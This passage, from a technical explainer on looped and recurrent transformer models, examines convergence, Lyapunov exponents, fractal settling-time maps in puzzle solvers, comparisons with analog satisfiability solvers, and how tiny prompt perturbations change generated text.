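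Huginn also has exceptions. On the GSM8K test set, about 0.02% of its tokens failed to settle, and some of these followed repeating orbits. A long system prompt describing Huginn's personality raised the share to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems then contained at least one such token. With padding tokens in place of that prompt, the share was 0.05%, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the increase. The exact numbers depend on hand-chosen thresholds. Behaviour this rare would barely affect an exponent averaged over many tokens.

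### Why input injection helps

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues also tested randomly initialized 12-layer models with several placements of the normalization layers. Every version was unstable without input injection. Adding it made most versions settle, but not the one with Ouro's placement. Ouro's drift may therefore come from both its lack of input injection and the placement of its normalization layers.

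Part of the explanation is a linear approximation. One pass of a loop can be written as

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e),

where A is the matrix that carries the old state forward and R contains the contributions of the transformer layers. Without injection, A is the identity matrix and carries every perturbation forward at full size. With injection, A is half of the learned mixing matrix. If a state has D numbers per token, a common initialization gives the entries of this matrix a standard deviation of √(2/(3D)). By the circular law, the largest eigenvalue of A then has a size of about √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, so the carried part of the state shrinks.

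The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue. In three retrofitted models, it was still only 0.45 to 0.52 after training. Huginn's value was 0.24, but the approximation doesn't apply because Huginn normalizes its running state.

However, the spectral radius of A doesn't determine the stability of the whole loop. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* points out that the Jacobian of the full pass generally has a larger spectral radius, because the transformer layers' output also depends on the state. In the scalar loop h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + tanh(0.8h(t)), the first term halves the state, but small perturbations from zero grow by 30% per pass. Conversely, the loop h(t+1) = h(t) − 0.5 tanh(h(t)) carries the whole state forward and still converges to zero.

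### Parcae's constraint

*Parcae* builds the condition on A into the architecture. Each number in the state has its own carry factor, exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where a is a learned number and Δ is a learned positive step size. This factor is between 0 and 1 for any value of a.

The constraint keeps the state bounded because it shrinks the state on each pass, while normalization limits how much the transformer layers can add. For example, if each pass shrinks a number by at least 10% and then adds at most 1, a number that starts below 10 stays below 10. A bounded state could still be chaotic, so the constraint doesn't guarantee convergence, but in experiments Parcae's largest tested model settled within 128 loops.

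Constraining A mainly helps with training. Prairie and colleagues, who developed Parcae, trained looped models at five learning rates. The unconstrained design converged only at the lowest rate, a version that normalizes the running state converged at the lowest two, and Parcae converged at all five. In the unconstrained runs that diverged, the learned A had a spectral radius of at least 1.

At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae scored 28.4 on Core, a collection of benchmark tasks, compared with 25.4 for an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data. But Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it applies about 3.3 times as many layers to each token. When models of equal size also had equal training compute, looping lowered the Core score at the smallest amounts of compute and raised it by one to two points at the largest.

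Prairie and colleagues ran Parcae models for up to twice as many loops as in training, but quality levelled off near the training number. The error approached its floor exponentially, and models trained with more loops took proportionally more loops to reach it. The constraint therefore keeps the answer from degrading during extra loops, without improving it.

Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of the carry factor more directly. They replaced the learned factors in a small Parcae model with one fixed number and trained separate copies with values from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 loops. At a factor of 1, the state kept growing beyond the trained range and the model's predictions got worse. The stable copies kept their quality in runs of up to 128 loops. Little else differed between the copies, so this is good evidence that stability helps a model tolerate extra loops. It is not evidence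 about chaos, because the unstable copy failed when its state grew, which can happen without a positive exponent.

### Convergence near a fixed point

Requiring the full Jacobian at the fixed point to have a spectral radius below 1 is a stronger condition than Parcae's, but it guarantees convergence only from states close enough to that point. Further away, the Jacobian is different and may stretch perturbations.

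The map x(n+1) = tanh(2x(n)) has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96. The slope at both is 0.17, so nearby trajectories approach them quickly. But two trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up at different fixed points, and the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 1.9. Measuring the spectral radius at either fixed point would not detect this sensitivity. In looped models that solve puzzles, the boundaries between regions that lead to different endpoints are a major source of sensitivity.

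This limitation matters in practice for Huginn because its starting state is random. Contraction around one trajectory doesn't prove that every starting state leads to the same fixed point.

### Training with a stability penalty

Looped models can also converge to a wrong answer, as Yang and colleagues found. They trained one-layer loops to add four-digit numbers in four passes. Versions that normalized only inside the layer stayed accurate for some extra passes, but their accuracy collapsed as their states grew. When the running state was normalized, it stayed bounded but settled at values that gave wrong answers.

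The STARS training method varies the number of loops at random during training and adds a penalty on the Jacobian at the state the loops reach. On the addition task, the trained model solved every test problem at every loop count tried.

They then used STARS to fine-tune Ouro-1.4B on 400,000 maths problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Loops | Original Ouro | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
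|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 75.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 74.5 |
| Average of five | 4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| Average of five | 8 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 65.6 |

STARS scored 12.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning at eight loops and 3.7 points higher at four. Its score still fell by 8.6 points when the number of loops doubled. Training took about twice the resources of ordinary fine-tuning.

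Ouro was originally trained with fewer than eight loops, but STARS training used a random number between 1 and 16, and roughly a fifth of the draws would have been eight or more. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training at that depth. The penalty also seems to contribute. When Yang and colleagues applied the random loops and the penalty separately, each slowed the decline in accuracy, and the combination generally slowed it most.

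It is less clear that STARS works by lowering the spectral radius, as intended. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral radius, multiplies a random vector by the Jacobian J many times until the vector lines up with the dominant direction. STARS uses a single step to save computation, so the penalty in the published algorithm is the squared length of J·v for a random unit vector v. Its average over all such vectors is the sum of J's squared singular values divided by the number of dimensions, which measures average stretching.

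The spectral radius and the average penalty can disagree. A two-dimensional map that multiplies one number by 1.2 and sets the other to zero has a spectral radius of 1.2 and is unstable, but its average penalty is only 0.72. The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5 and is stable, but its average penalty is 8.25. The accuracy gains are evidence that reducing typical amplification helps Ouro, but they don't show that the spectral radius is the reason.

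Too much contraction is harmful. On the addition task, a penalty weight of 0.1 worked well, but at 0.15 and 0.2 the model struggled to learn at all. One would expect this of a loop without input injection, because it has to preserve information about the problem from its starting state.

Without such training, Ouro gets much worse with further loops. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a data card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that its accuracy on GSM8K peaks at four loops, then falls steadily to near zero at 20, when the model produces endless repetition. Chaos could cause this decline, but so could a steady drift away from the states the output layer was trained on.

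### Rounding errors as a test

Rounding the values in a model's cache can test whether small but finite perturbations behave as the Jacobians predict. A looped model stores a separate set of attention keys and values for each loop. Storing them with fewer bits saves memory but perturbs every later calculation that uses them.

In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of this rounding on next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and compared it with a prediction from exact Jacobian-vector products. If the network responds linearly, halving the rounding error should reduce this divergence to a quarter.

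On typical texts, the Jacobian accurately predicted the effect of perturbations of a realistic size. For Ouro, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 0.8 and 1.25 for 19 of 21 storage formats, and the result held for all 24 formats tested on a new set of 136 texts. For Huginn, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.01 for seven of eight formats.

The totals over all texts were much less predictable, because a few tokens dominated them. In Ouro, only 7 of the 21 totals fell within the same range. In the text with the largest discrepancy for one 4-bit format, the prediction was 11.5 times too high, and a single token accounted for 93% of it. The Jacobian correctly predicted the effect of much smaller errors, but the response levelled off before the error reached its actual size. In all 19 cases examined in a follow-up by Lu and colleagues, nearly all of the overprediction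 came from errors in the first two loops.

For one text, the prediction for Huginn was instead too low, and 4-bit rounding had 31 times the predicted effect. Doubling the error from half to full size multiplied the divergence by 54 instead of the expected 4 and changed the most likely next token. The cause was an error in the loop's last layer during the eighth pass, which Lu and colleagues estimate grew about sevenfold over the following passes before the loop began to shrink it.

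This growth is compatible with Huginn's negative exponents because they average over the whole run. In that text, the largest eigenvalue of the loop's Jacobian was mostly between 1.04 and 1.23 in passes 10 to 22, but around −0.95 near the end. Nine of 64 texts had an expanding direction in the middle passes. However, expansion was a poor warning sign, because the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.01 with or without it. Lu and colleagues call expansion necessary for the sudden change, but a single example isn't enough to show that.

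The negative eigenvalue also indicates that Huginn's convergence can be slow. A perturbation multiplied by −0.95 at each pass alternates in sign and takes about 14 passes to halve in size. If −0.95 were the dominant eigenvalue at the fixed point, the largest Lyapunov exponent would be about −0.05 per pass, and 32 passes would reduce a perturbation only about fivefold.

As Huginn approaches its fixed point, successive loops store nearly the same keys and values, so they also make nearly the same rounding errors, with a correlation of 0.87 in the last eight loops. Such similar errors could add up, but the output responded to errors in neighbouring loops along almost perpendicular directions, so interactions between loops produced only 14% of the predicted effect.

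Lu and colleagues replaced Huginn's random starting noise with a fixed state for each text, and they perturbed the stored keys and values at every loop rather than perturbing the hidden state once. The results test linear response but don't give a Lyapunov exponent for either model. The perturbations' effect on answers depends on the amount of rounding. When Ouro stored its whole cache in 4-bit numbers, its accuracy on 1,119 GSM8K problems fell from 60.4% to 59.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

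## Why are looped models more sensitive on hard puzzles?

The most detailed explanation so far is that hard puzzles have many nearly correct answers, which delay a model for very different lengths of time. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao, Quinn and Gilpin show that a small change in the starting state can greatly change how many loops a model needs on a harder puzzle, even when the answer stays the same. Their evidence for this sensitivity is good, but they have weaker evidence for their claim that hard problems make such slowdowns inevitable.

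### Mapping the number of loops

Looped puzzle solvers usually start from an arbitrary hidden state, such as a random vector. Lai and colleagues keep the model and the puzzle fixed and vary only this state. They choose a random state z0 and two random perpendicular directions u and v, then start the model from

z0 + a·u + b·v

at every point (a, b) of a 200 × 200 grid. For Sudoku, this grid is a flat slice through a space of about 50,000 dimensions.

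Lai and colleagues decode the hidden state into an answer after each loop. The settling time is the number of loops until this answer stops changing. To map the slice, they colour its 40,000 grid points by settling time. On harder puzzles, regions with different settling times interleave in finer patterns that resemble fractals. The researchers call these regions basins, although a basin usually means the set of starting states that lead to the same endpoint.

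They tested four tasks with different models, and repeated two of the tests with a second model:

| Task | Model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | Equilibrium Reasoners | None |
| Mazes on a 30 × 30 grid | Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) | Equilibrium Reasoners |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | Parcae with 140 million parameters, fine-tuned | A small looped transformer |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual riddles | Tiny Recursive Model | None |

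*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) describes training with random starting states and injected noise, which should help different starting states reach the same answer. Lai and colleagues switched the noise off, so each starting state gave only one trajectory.

### Basin entropy and the uncertainty exponent

To compute the basin entropy, Lai and colleagues divide a map into small boxes. For each box they calculate −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of starting states in the box with a particular settling time. They then average the results over all the boxes. A box in which every run takes 7 loops has an entropy of zero. If half the runs take 7 loops and half take 12, the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

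For each combination of model and task, they used at least 300 slices and found that basin entropy rose strongly with average settling time. They treat settling time as a measure of difficulty, so both quantities come from the same map. Part of the correlation may be automatic, because settling times are whole numbers and a longer average allows more distinct values. A smooth but steep map can also have high basin entropy. For example, if settling time rises by one loop every two grid points, a box five points wide can contain three values in the proportions 2:2:1, which gives an entropy of 1.05 without any fractal structure.

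The uncertainty exponent α is a better test because it compares different scales. Let f(ε) be the fraction of pairs of starting states a distance ε apart that have different settling times. On a fractal map, f(ε) is proportional to ε^α. If the regions have smooth boundaries, α is 1, and halving the distance halves the fraction. At α = 0.2, halving the distance reduces the fraction by only 13%. The boundary in a two-dimensional slice has dimension 2 − α, which is 1.8 in this case, compared with 1 for an ordinary curve.

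For the statistics over many puzzles, Lai and colleagues calculated α from distances of one to five grid points, a range too narrow to show that a boundary is fractal. Smooth boundaries packed more tightly than the grid can resolve would give an α close to zero, because nearly all pairs would differ at all five distances. Lai and colleagues therefore also magnified individual maps repeatedly.

Some models' maps stayed about equally complex under magnification. Others were "slim" fractals, whose measured dimension falls at finer scales until the boundaries are ordinary curves. Lai and colleagues compare the models with slim fractals to a double pendulum with friction, which moves chaotically only while it has enough energy. They expect most reasoning models to behave similarly, because the tendency to converge on an answer acts like friction.

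A map with a fixed loop limit should look simple under enough magnification, because a limited number of passes through an ordinary smooth network can fold a boundary only so many times. This makes little practical difference if the fine structure extends down to the size of real perturbations, such as rounding errors.

Lai and colleagues also write that even an infinitesimal change can lengthen the settling time by orders of magnitude. This can happen only exactly on a boundary, since a small enough change anywhere else doesn't affect the settling time. Equilibrium Reasoners ran for at most 24 loops, so their settling time can't increase more than 24-fold.

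### The fast Lyapunov indicator

The settling-time map shows when runs finish but not whether they took the same route. To compare routes, Lai and colleagues use their version of the fast Lyapunov indicator, which is the largest distance between the decoded answers of neighbouring runs at any loop. Astronomers developed the original indicator to study the stability of asteroid orbits.

This version is the largest distance between two runs, not a growth rate as its name suggests. Lai and colleagues take no logarithm and do not divide by the number of loops or by the initial gap. If the largest distance is 5, the indicator is 5 whether the runs reach it at loop 3 or at loop 20. A large value therefore shows that neighbouring runs passed through different answers, but not that the gap grew exponentially.

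Runs on puzzles with a larger indicator also changed their decoded answer more often. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two neighbouring runs never change their decoded answers and finish with the same one, the distance between them is zero throughout.

### Nearly correct answers as saddle points

Lai and colleagues propose that the delays arise as follows:

1. The state approaches a saddle point that represents a nearly correct answer, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a path that ends in a dead end.
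2. Close to the saddle point, each loop changes the state very little, so the decoded answer hardly changes.
3. A small component of the state along an unstable direction grows until it carries the state away. Neighbouring trajectories can leave in different directions or after different numbers of loops.
4. Some trajectories go straight to the solution, while others pass near further saddle points.
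5. All of them eventually reach the solution, and the gaps between them close.

Suppose the component along the unstable direction grows by 20% per loop. If it starts at 0.001, it takes about 38 loops to reach 1. If it starts at 0.000001, it takes about 76. Trajectories that start with the smallest component along this direction therefore take the longest to move away from the saddle point.

A single saddle point would produce only a simple line of long delays across the map, so the fine structure requires several saddle points. Trajectories spread out as they leave the first one, and some then land on either side of the next, which divides the map again. Lai and colleagues compare this to Plinko, a game in which discs bounce down through rows of pegs.

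Two-dimensional projections of the trajectories support this mechanism. The faster trajectories went directly to the solution, while the slower ones made detours past apparent saddle points. The states near those points decoded to nearly correct answers.

Slow movement alone doesn't prove that a saddle point is present. For example, the map x → x + x² + 0.0001 takes about 300 steps to pass x = 0 although it has no fixed point. All trajectories coming from the left slow down for about the same time and leave in the same direction. The fast Lyapunov indicator is therefore useful evidence, because it shows that neighbouring trajectories take different routes. Locating the fixed points in the released models and counting the unstable eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each one would provide more direct evidence.

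No one seems to have directly replied to the maps or independently replicated them yet. However, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, had already found a similar pattern in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a looped puzzle solver that Lai and colleagues did not map. On a typical hard Sudoku that HRM solved, the error fell to a fairly low level, stayed there for many passes while the state lingered near a wrong answer, and then suddenly dropped to zero.

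For one puzzle, Ren and Liu also mapped how quickly HRM found the solution from different starting states. It needed one or two passes from states closer to the correct fixed point, but from states closer to the wrong one it needed many more or never reached the solution. Along the line from the wrong answer to the correct one, the number of rule violations rose slightly before falling to zero, so the wrong answer appeared to be a shallow local minimum.

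Ren and Liu describe the wrong fixed points as attractors, but the mechanism of Lai and colleagues requires saddle points. Both may occur. A trajectory that has settled at an attractor can't leave without a disturbance, so escape without one suggests a saddle point or a slow region with no fixed point. A trajectory that never escapes suggests an attractor.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports quantitative evidence for the wrong attractors across many puzzles. It also reports that HRM refined its Sudoku answers gradually on average, but solved mazes with one dominant correction followed by small adjustments. The gradual average is compatible with the sudden jumps that Ren and Liu describe, because jumps at different times on different puzzles average to a smooth curve.

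### Oscillations near the solution

A model can also settle slowly after it has found the right answer. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found that near a solution, part of the remaining gap alternates in sign in FPRM and spirals in HRM, and this part shrinks more slowly than the rest. If each loop multiplies the size of this part by r, it takes ln 1000/(−ln r) loops to shrink a thousandfold, or about 31 loops at r = 0.8 and 135 at r = 0.95.

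To test whether this part causes the delay, Park and Rusch removed it once from a state near the solution and let the unmodified model continue. In FPRM, the rest of the state settled sooner, by close to the number of loops they had predicted from the Jacobian, and the decoded answer did not change. Their predictions for HRM were about as accurate. This kind of intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than the projected trajectories used as evidence for saddle points.

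The two explanations don't compete directly. Lai and colleagues count loops only until the decoded answer stops changing, so later oscillations in the hidden state don't affect their maps unless they alter the answer. The oscillations may still be useful, since FPRM solved fewer puzzles when Park and Rusch repeatedly suppressed the alternating part before the answer had settled.

The hidden state may not reach a fixed point. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) ran the public FPRM model on 1,000 Sudokus. It solved 89% of them, but another pass would have changed the final state by about 3% of its size in the median case, and by at least 0.1% in every case. They also ran 128 puzzles for 8,000 steps without letting the model stop, and a local test still found an expanding direction in 75% of the puzzles.

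Daulbaev and colleagues present this second result as a diagnostic, because the test can indicate expansion even when the largest eigenvalue is below 1. Still, it weakens Lai and colleagues' inference that no sustained chaos occurs, which they base on the claim that all trajectories must converge to a single fixed point when a model solves a puzzle. For FPRM on Sudoku, the answer may settle while the hidden state keeps moving.

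### Does the starting state change the final answer?

Lai and colleagues mainly report statistics on how long runs take and the route they follow. They excluded slices on which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final answer, which removes most of the cases in which the starting state determines the answer. They also excluded slices on which more than 1% of the runs hit the loop limit, which removes many of the slowest puzzles. As they describe it, the first rule requires the runs to agree but not to be correct, so a slice on which every run ends at the same wrong answer would pass it.

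*Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) gives an idea of how often the Tiny Recursive Model gets stuck for good. It examines about 65,000 Sudokus and divides the model's failures into runs that did not converge and runs that settled on a wrong answer. A new model solved 89.9% of the puzzles in the first group, 98.0% of those in the second and 90.9% of the two groups combined. These percentages imply that about 88% of the failures had not converged and about 12% had settled on a wrong answer.

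*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave the Tiny Recursive Model up to 6,400 steps per puzzle. The model found the solution at some point for 98.2% of Sudokus, up from 86.0%, which removes 87% of the failures. The close match with the previous figure suggests that most of the Sudoku failures were long transients.

On the Maze-Hard test, by contrast, the same extra steps left the share of solved mazes at 91.6%. Shi and colleagues found that some failures persisted through both extra steps and random perturbations of the hidden state, because the trajectories converged to wrong attractors. To fix these failures, they change the input, for example by adding a tentative entry to the puzzle, and start again from the same hidden state. With a program to check the answers, this raised the share to 100.0%.

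Changing the input changes the map that the loop repeats, so it can remove a wrong attractor instead of just moving the state away from it. Shi and colleagues verified this with computer-assisted proofs for small models that solve 4 × 4 Sudokus. Lai and colleagues tended to exclude slices with several such attractors, so we can't tell from their statistics how common this more serious kind of sensitivity is.

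### Learning to solve linear equations

To see how the fractal maps arise, Lai and colleagues trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight linear equations in eight variables. All calculations were modulo 3, so each variable was 0, 1 or 2 and there were 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate solutions.

Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers. Each trajectory moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point. The settling-time maps were not fractal, and all the FTLEs were negative.

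After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost stability and became saddle points, and trajectories began to reach the correct solution. Accuracy and basin entropy rose abruptly at the same time. The Jacobian also acquired eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1, which is direct evidence of instability that the projected trajectories can't provide.

I think this experiment also shows why it matters what "more sensitive" refers to, because training made the final answer less sensitive to the starting point but made the time taken to reach it more sensitive. Before the change, two neighbouring starts on opposite sides of a boundary gave different final answers, even though typical FTLEs were negative. Afterwards, they gave the same answer but could take very different times to reach it.

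Lai and colleagues then separated the variables into two groups. Some can be found by substitution. For example, x1 = 2 and x1 + x2 = 1 give x2 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3. Others need elimination over several steps. For example, if x3 + x4 = 0 and x3 + 2x4 = 1, subtracting the first equation from the second gives x4 = 1, and then x3 = 2. Only the variables that needed elimination had positive FTLEs.

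They conclude that the model's method of elimination produces the transient chaos. The timing is consistent with this, but the evidence comes from one small model whose accuracy, stability and basin entropy all changed at the same time. Variables that need elimination probably also take more loops to settle, which gives perturbations more time to grow. Comparing them with variables that settle equally late but don't need elimination would separate the two effects. A positive FTLE over a short run can also come from non-normal growth, although the saddle points make chaos more plausible here.

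### Chaos in continuous-time satisfiability solvers

Researchers had linked hard puzzles to transient chaos long before looped language models. In a satisfiability problem, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, such as "x1 or x3 or not x9". Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2011), in *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction*, replaced each variable with a number s between −1 (false) and 1 (true). The cost of the example clause is then

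K = (1 − s1)(1 − s3)(1 + s9)/8,

which is zero if any of the three conditions holds exactly.

The solver moves downhill on the sum of a·K² over all clauses. Each clause's weight a grows at the rate a·K, so the weight of a clause that stays unsatisfied grows exponentially until it pushes the state out of any local minimum. Theoretical arguments and simulations indicate that the solver finds a solution whenever one exists.

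Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai varied two of the starting values over a 400 × 400 grid, much as Lai and colleagues later did with hidden states. With few constraints, the regions of starting values that led to different solutions had smooth boundaries. As they added constraints, these boundaries and the maps of search time became fractal. Unlike the later statistics on looped models, these maps include cases where a small change in the starting values leads to a different solution.

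In *The Chaos Within Sudoku*, Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012) then applied the solver to Sudokus, which have only one solution. They started each puzzle from more than 10,000 random states and found that the fraction of unsolved runs fell roughly as exp(−κt), where t is the solver's time and κ is the escape rate. The average search lasts about 1/κ, which was about 6.5 time units for typical easy puzzles from one website and about 3,800 for Platinum Blonde, the hardest puzzle they tested.

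The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how fast trajectories separate during the search, while the escape rate measures how soon the search ends. A harder puzzle can therefore have much longer chaotic transients without having a larger exponent. Plotting the fraction of looped-model runs that have not settled after each loop would allow a direct comparison with these solvers.

Sumi, Varga and colleagues (2016), in *Order-to-chaos transition in the hardness of random Boolean satisfiability problems*, traced the chaos to solutions that had disappeared. Suppose that x1, x2 and x3 are true in every solution of some group. Adding the clause "not x1 or not x2 or not x3" rules out the whole group but raises the energy of all its members equally. The valley in the energy landscape therefore remains and delays the solver, even though there is no longer a solution at the bottom. Lai and colleagues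 explain saddle points in looped models the same way. In a maze, for example, a new wall might block a route that used to be correct.

### Does hardness cause the chaos?

Sumi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that chaos always comes from the problem's difficulty. Their solver becomes chaotic on some systems of linear equations modulo 2, although Gaussian elimination solves such systems in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with their size. The training task of Lai and colleagues, linear equations modulo 3, is easy in the same sense. The method the network learned therefore explains the positive exponents in their experiment better than any unavoidable complexity of the task does.

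Hard problems may make every known method slow in the worst case, but they don't require a method to be sensitive to its starting state. For example, trying every candidate in a fixed order takes far too long on large puzzles, but the search follows a simple, predictable path.

Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai warn against concluding that a problem is hard because a black-box solver behaves in a complicated way. They accept that conclusion only if the solver exploits the structure of the problem and performs at least as well as other methods. Lai and colleagues don't show that their networks meet the second condition.

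Difficulty also depends on how one measures it. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) compares the escape rate with other measures. One based on clause lengths gave almost the same classification as the escape rate. But one based on the solving procedure rated all five levels of one website's "extreme" Sudokus as hard, while the escape rate put them in the middle category.

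How hard a puzzle is for a trained network also depends on the training data. Ren and Liu found that HRM, which solved 55% of very hard Sudokus, sometimes failed on a grid with a single empty cell. When it reached a correct answer on a very easy puzzle, it kept that answer through the remaining passes only about 75% of the time. After Ren and Liu added partly solved puzzles to the training data, these failures disappeared.

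## How does a small perturbation change generated text?

A small perturbation usually leaves the text unchanged for a while and then changes it abruptly. The hidden states of the perturbed and original runs differ from the start, but the text changes only when the runs choose different tokens. Each run then continues from a different text, and the outputs quickly diverge. A Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which tiny differences grow or shrink, so its sign doesn't reliably predict whether or when the text will change.

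### The token threshold

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so a perturbation changes the text only if it gives a different token the highest logit. If the top token leads the runner-up by a margin m, the perturbation has to raise the runner-up's logit by more than m relative to the top token's for the runner-up to be picked instead.

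Suppose a perturbation shifts this difference by 0.1 at the first step and by 20% less at each later step:

| Step | Top two logits | Margin | Shift | Margin after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 and 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 1.900 |
| 2 | 6.20 and 5.30 | 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 5.90 and 5.60 | 0.30 | 0.064 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 5.81 and 5.77 | 0.04 | 0.051 | −0.011 |

The perturbation's effect shrinks at a rate of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 per token, but the fourth token still changes because the margin shrinks faster. From the fifth step on, the two runs read different tokens, whose vectors are usually far apart, so the difference between the runs suddenly becomes large.

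Conversely, a perturbation can grow for many steps without changing the text if the margins stay wide. Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over, are an extreme case. Farid measured the smallest margin in each cycle of such loops under greedy decoding. It typically grew for three or four cycles and then levelled off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2, 3.6 in Pythia-160M and 4.8 in Pythia-1B, the largest model tested. A perturbation that shifts the logits by 0.1 can't break a loop with margins this wide.

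### A latent phase and then a jump

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. Their prompts asked for long explanations of topics such as propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They used greedy decoding to avoid randomness from sampling. For each prompt, they compared runs that differed only in a small random vector added to the prompt's embeddings, with a length between 0.00025 and 0.0005. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic set the lower limit. Much larger perturbations could have changed the first token, leaving no latent phase to study.

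About 90% of the pairs of runs behaved much like the example in the table. At first both runs chose the same tokens, and their newest hidden states sometimes moved closer together. When the runs first chose different tokens, the distance between these states jumped and soon saturated. The remaining pairs had less regular distance curves.

The jump explains why the researchers' exponential curves usually fitted poorly. The fitted rate, which doubles when distance is measured by cosine, mainly reflects when the jump happens. For example, if the distance stays at 0.001 and then jumps to 1 at token 100, the average growth rate is (ln 1000)/100 ≈ 0.07 per token. If the same jump happens at token 500, the rate is 0.014, although the distance didn't grow steadily in either case.

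### First-divergence time

Jaca and colleagues therefore also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated until the two runs first choose different tokens. It requires neither a distance measure nor a choice of fitting range. They found that it varied widely between pairs of runs, and they compared it to the Lyapunov time, the inverse of the largest exponent.

The comparison is imperfect because the Lyapunov time depends only on the system, whereas the first-divergence time also depends on the size of the perturbation. This dependence on size can help identify what causes the divergence. Suppose that 1% of steps have a margin below 0.1, spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A perturbation that always reduces the margin by 0.01 then changes about one token in 1,000. If the perturbation is ten times smaller, the first change occurs after about 10,000 tokens on average, which is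 ten times as long.

If the perturbation grew exponentially, the delay would be much shorter. At an exponent of 0.1 per token, a perturbation ten times smaller would reach the same size only (ln 10)/0.1 ≈ 23 tokens later. Measuring when the text first diverges for perturbations of very different sizes could therefore distinguish occasional near ties from steady growth. The range of 0.00025 to 0.0005 covers only a factor of two, so this test would need higher-precision arithmetic to allow smaller perturbations.

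Some pairs of runs may not diverge before the text ends. Leaving them out would make the model look more sensitive than it is, so it is better to plot the share of pairs that still match after each token.

### Restricting the attention window

To find out how the perturbation travels from the prompt to later tokens, Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a sliding window of the most recent tokens. They used perturbations of length 0.0001 for this test. The effect of the window size was not monotonic:

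- **One token:** The runs never diverged, because each token could attend only to itself.
- **Very small windows:** The runs diverged almost immediately. The researchers attribute this to the large influence of the few perturbed tokens in the window.
- **Intermediate windows:** The runs stayed identical for the whole measured length. The shared context limited the perturbation's effect on the first generated tokens, and the prompt then dropped out of the window.
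- **Large windows:** The runs diverged again, but later, because the perturbed prompt stayed within reach.

With an intermediate window, the two runs carry out exactly the same calculation once the perturbed prompt can no longer influence new tokens and all the generated tokens agree. If every layer has a sliding window, the prompt's influence can outlast a single window, because each layer can pass it on to slightly later tokens. The influence eventually ends because the number of layers is limited.

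This is good evidence that attention keeps the perturbation available to later tokens, but much weaker evidence that attention carries chaotic growth. Attention is the only part of a transformer that passes hidden-state information between tokens, so blocking it would stop a perturbation from spreading whether or not the perturbation was growing.

### Is the model chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues conclude that language models show "hallmark signatures of chaos", although they also write that the largest exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete. Their evidence that this model is sensitive is convincing, but chaos in the usual sense requires typical tiny perturbations to grow exponentially. The perturbations in this experiment were tiny only before the first differing token, and during that period the measured exponent was negative in the typical pair.

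The newest token's hidden state is only part of the full state, so the distance between the two runs could shrink there while growing elsewhere. But the architecture limits such growth. As long as both runs produce the same tokens, they differ only because of the perturbed prompt, which affects later tokens through attention. Each time this effect passes from one token to a later one, it also moves up a layer, so it can pass through at most 28 layers before it reaches an output, whether the text is 10 or 1,000 tokens long.

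Normalization bounds the vectors that enter each attention and feed-forward block, and the attention weights for each token add up to 1. Each layer can therefore multiply the largest difference at any token by at most a fixed factor, however long the text is. The combined limit for 28 layers may be very high, but it doesn't rise with the number of generated tokens. A perturbation of the prompt thus can't have a positive long-run exponent per token when the text is held fixed. A recurrent network has no such limit, because the perturbation passes through the network again at every step.

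The paper also reports the Jacobians of individual parts of the model, which show that both feed-forward blocks and attention layers can stretch perturbations. A small perturbation grew quickly in the early layers, then stayed about the same size and shrank near the end. This explains how a tiny change in the prompt can noticeably change the logits. But this growth happens across layers within one pass through the model, so we can infer little from it about growth from token to token.

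Two other pieces of evidence are indirect. Recurrence plots, which mark pairs of times when the hidden state is similar, contained many short diagonal lines, as they do for the Lorenz system. Estimates of the trajectory's dimension were also far below the hidden state's 1,536 dimensions. Both results are consistent with chaos, but any coherent text that returns to earlier topics in slightly different words might produce them too.

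The exponent could also reasonably be defined as measuring growth from a one-token difference, since that is the smallest possible change to a text. Under this definition, the chaos interpretation would require evidence that the difference grows exponentially after the first differing token, but in the experiment the difference mostly jumped and then saturated.

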